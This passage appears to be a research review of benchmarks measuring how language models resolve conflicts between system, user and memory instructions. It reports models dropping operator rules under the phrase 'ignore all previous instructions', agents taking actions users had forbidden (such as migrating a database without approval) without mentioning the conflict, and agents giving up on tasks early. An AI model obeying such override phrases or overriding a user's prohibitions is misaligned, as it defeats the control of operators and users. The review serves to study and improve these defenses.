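| Qwen2 72B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 35.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9% | 68.4% | 10.8% |

Moving the rule to the system message lowered these models' scores by 4 points on average, and adding a conflicting user rule lowered them by another 52. The original rules and the checks stayed the same, so harder constraints can't explain the drop. In 87% of the failures on these formatting tasks, the model followed only the user's rule.

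The reference score is a poor predictor of how a model will handle a conflict between a rule and the user's request. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored less than a point apart without a conflict and 35 points apart with one. The rank correlation between the reference and conflict scores is 0.49, which is indistinguishable from zero with six models.

Zhang and colleagues also extended the prompts to two turns by adding a model response and a second user message. They varied which parts of the conversation conflicted with the rule that the model was supposed to follow:

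| Where the rule is | What conflicts with it | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Nothing | 79.6% |
| System message | Part or all of the first turn | 59.5% to 68.9% |
| System message | The user's messages in both turns | 17.7% |
| Latest user message | The first turn | 84.2% |

Models could evidently ignore an earlier instruction in favour of a later one, scoring 84.2% when that was correct, but they scored 17.7% when they had to ignore the later one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high score to training in which users change their requests mid-conversation and the model learns to go along. That training is useful, but it doesn't teach a model when a new request lacks the authority to replace an old rule.

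### Conflicts over five turns

Formatting rules are a small part of what operators write. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2024) contains 500 system messages based on real ones from online logs, each paired with five user messages. Of the 2,500 user messages, 549 conflict with the system message. GPT-4o judged whether each response met the relevant constraints, and it agreed with human judges more than 94% of the time.

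The 16 models met every relevant constraint in 57% of responses to compatible messages and 48% of responses to conflicting ones. This 9-point gap is far smaller than the gap in IHEval. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell by 69 points in IHEval when instructions conflicted, but by fewer than 2 points here.

This is partly because SysBench requires a response to satisfy both the system message and the user when the two are compatible, but only the system message when they conflict. The messages in the two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison is less controlled than IHEval's. Still, it may be easier for a model to recognise a request that falls outside its role than to choose between two formatting rules that are equally easy to follow.

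SysBench suggests that when models differ widely, their scores on requests compatible with the rules rank them in roughly the same order as their scores on requests that conflict with the rules. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.91 across all 16 models, whose scores on compatible requests range from 29% to 78%.

Few models completed a whole conversation without breaking a constraint. GPT-4o met every constraint in 76.4% of its responses, but only about 32% of its conversations had five fully compliant responses. If its failures were independent, we would expect 26%, so the compounding of failures over five responses is enough to explain the low figure.

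### Newer models

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of opposing rules, such as answering in JSON or in plain English. When given only one rule, every model followed it more than 94% of the time, regardless of message type. When the system message contained one rule and the user message the opposite, the models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time. The single-rule scores are all so high that they can't predict this range.

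A model might follow the system message only because it comes first. To check this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both rules in a single user message and measured how often the model followed the first. Gemma 4 31B followed a rule 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system message than when it came first in the user message, so it gave the system message more authority. Llama 3.1 8B followed the rule 29 points less often when it was in the system message. Pressure from the user can reduce compliance further. Telling the model to ignore all previous instructions cut compliance to 2% or less for both Llama models in the study.

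Stronger models are better at following the system message when the user's request conflicts with it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 models and settings, which on average followed the system message in 84.6% of conflicts and passed 96.6% of similar tests without a conflict. Under conflict, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and Qwen3 235B 60.4%.

The average also depended on what the system message required:

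| Rule in the system message | Average compliance under conflict |
|---|---|
| Keep to permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| Use a tool only with permitted details | 91.5% |
| Keep to a format | 84.5% |
| Report information accurately and completely | 84.5% |
| Do not disclose certain information | 82.0% |
| Do not use certain tools | 71.0% |

The bottom row matters most for agents, because the actions they are forbidden to take are usually tool calls. Its average is low largely because models respected a ban on every tool only 53.2% of the time. They respected a ban on a single tool 89.5% of the time. An airline is more likely to prohibit one action than all of them, so the second figure is probably the better guide to how its agent would behave. But each test had only one user message, so the tests didn't measure whether models still respect a ban when a customer asks again.

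### Refusing and acting

On these results, one might expect agents to do worst when they have to refuse a customer. The scores on τ²-Bench point the other way. In *PolicyGuide*, GPT-5.4 without any added software was better at refusing forbidden changes than at completing permitted ones, not only for the airline but in all three businesses. These are its success rates on a single attempt:

| Business | Must refuse | Must act |
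|---|---|---|
| Airline | 86.5% (24 tasks) | 43.3% (26 tasks) |
| Shop | 92.9% (7 tasks) | 79.2% (107 tasks) |
| Telecom | 72.1% (43 tasks) | 18.0% (71 tasks) |

An agent that misunderstands the request or gives up can still pass a task that calls for a refusal, so these results don't show that GPT-5.4 is mainly too strict with customers. *Think Before You Act* (2026) identifies giving up too early as the main failure in the telecom tasks, which fits the low score for acting there. In the earlier notation for rules that an agent satisfies by default, d is high for a refusal and close to zero for a change.

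*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) likewise identifies tasks where refusal is correct as the ones where outcome and behaviour scores diverge. The final records can't show whether the agent applied the rule or never reached the point where the rule was needed.

The overall score also depends on how many tasks call for a refusal. Nearly half of the airline tasks do, and GPT-5.4 passed 64% overall. If only 10% of an airline's customers wanted something forbidden, the same success rates on the two kinds of task would give an overall score of 48%. The agent would still fail about one in seven of the requests it should refuse, and those failures could be more damaging than the others.

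A fairer comparison would use the same request in both cases, as Li and colleagues did when they varied whether a customer could book a driving test. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) builds 96 pairs of a blocked and a feasible request from τ²-Bench's shop tasks. In the blocked version, the customer's order may lack something the change requires, and the agent should identify the obstacle and leave the records unchanged. The obstacles are not limited to company rules, but an operator could build similar pairs for its own policy.

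### When neither source has authority

In τ-bench, the policy is always right. Agents with long-term memory can face conflicts where nobody has decided which source they should follow. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) tested 52 conflicts between a user's stored preferences and a company's written procedure. In one, the agent's memory records that the user always deploys software to an old server, while the procedure requires a new one. The user asks the agent only to start the deployment. Pandey treats neither source as correct and records only which one the agent follows.

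The table shows how often the written procedure won when the stored preference came second, closer to the user's request:

| Type of conflict | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as which server to use | 52% | 81% | 88% |
| Format of the answer | 39% | 32% | 87% |
| Steps to carry out | 48% | 84% | 94% |
| Permission to act | 77% | 97% | 28% |

The models differed most when the procedure required an action that the user had prohibited, such as migrating a database without approval. Llama 3.3 70B almost always took the action, while GPT-OSS 20B usually didn't.

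Order also mattered. When Pandey moved the procedure closer to the request, all three models followed it more often in conflicts over facts and over steps. This resembles the preference for the latest instruction in IHEval, but it didn't hold for conflicts over format, where both Llama models followed the procedure less often and GPT-OSS followed it as often as before.

The agents rarely mentioned the conflict. In 98.8% of the runs where they resolved it with a tool call, they wrote no text. I hesitate to call this concealment, because τ-bench's airline policy forbids sending a message alongside a tool call, and an agent in a longer conversation could explain its choice afterward, though by then it may have migrated the database.

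### Telling the model whose rules win

A model that obeys the user over the operator has still followed an instruction. One could therefore argue that it is able to follow instructions but has the wrong priorities, and that telling it whose instructions come first should be enough to correct this.

In IHEval, Zhang and colleagues added a paragraph to the system message that stated the full order of priority and told the model how to resolve conflicts, but it didn't work. Llama 3.1 70B's average score across the benchmark's nine tasks rose only from 14.0% to 17.1%. GPT-4o's score on tasks such as translation and classification fell from 71.7% to 65.7%.

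Telling a model to ignore attempts to override a rule works much better with newer models. McCauley and colleagues compared a plainly stated rule with a stronger version that added this instruction. Average compliance on the same 99 conflicts rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, which eliminated more than two thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 went from 98.4% to 100%, and Qwen3 235B from 33.1% to 70.6%. The stronger version also included other restrictions, so the added instruction may not account for all of the improvement.

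A third version also prescribed the exact wording of the refusal, and average compliance fell to 85.0%. A model could fail this version by refusing in different words, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that more models followed the user's request instead of the rule.

Pandey found a similar split between stronger and weaker models after adding a sentence saying that the written procedure took absolute precedence. GPT-OSS 20B then followed the procedure in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of conflict. Llama 3.1 8B still went against it in 59% of conflicts over facts and 64% of conflicts over steps.

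Training can also change a model's priorities without making it more capable in general. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts built from easy constraints, such as including the word "kiwi", so that failures would come from the conflict and not from the task. Its score on a separate test of conflicts between operator and user rose from 83% to 95%, while its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, stayed at 83%. Its answers to ordinary requests became slightly worse, beating those of an older model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

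So for strong models, most of the gap in a simple conflict between operator and user seems to come from how they prioritize instructions. With more sources of instructions, knowing the order of priority isn't enough. Pandey cites results from ManyIH-Bench, which labels instructions with up to 12 levels of priority. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5% on it, although it scores above 99% on conventional tests with two levels. Some of that drop probably comes from having more instructions to satisfy at once, but the model also has to work out which ones still apply.

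A general statement of priority can also lead an agent to override a user's prohibitions. In Pandey's conflicts over permission, GPT-OSS 20B violated the user's prohibition in 28% of runs without the added sentence and in 90% with it, even though the sentence didn't mention permissions or safety. An operator that wants its agent to respect such prohibitions would have to say so explicitly, for example by giving its policy precedence over what users request but not over what they forbid.
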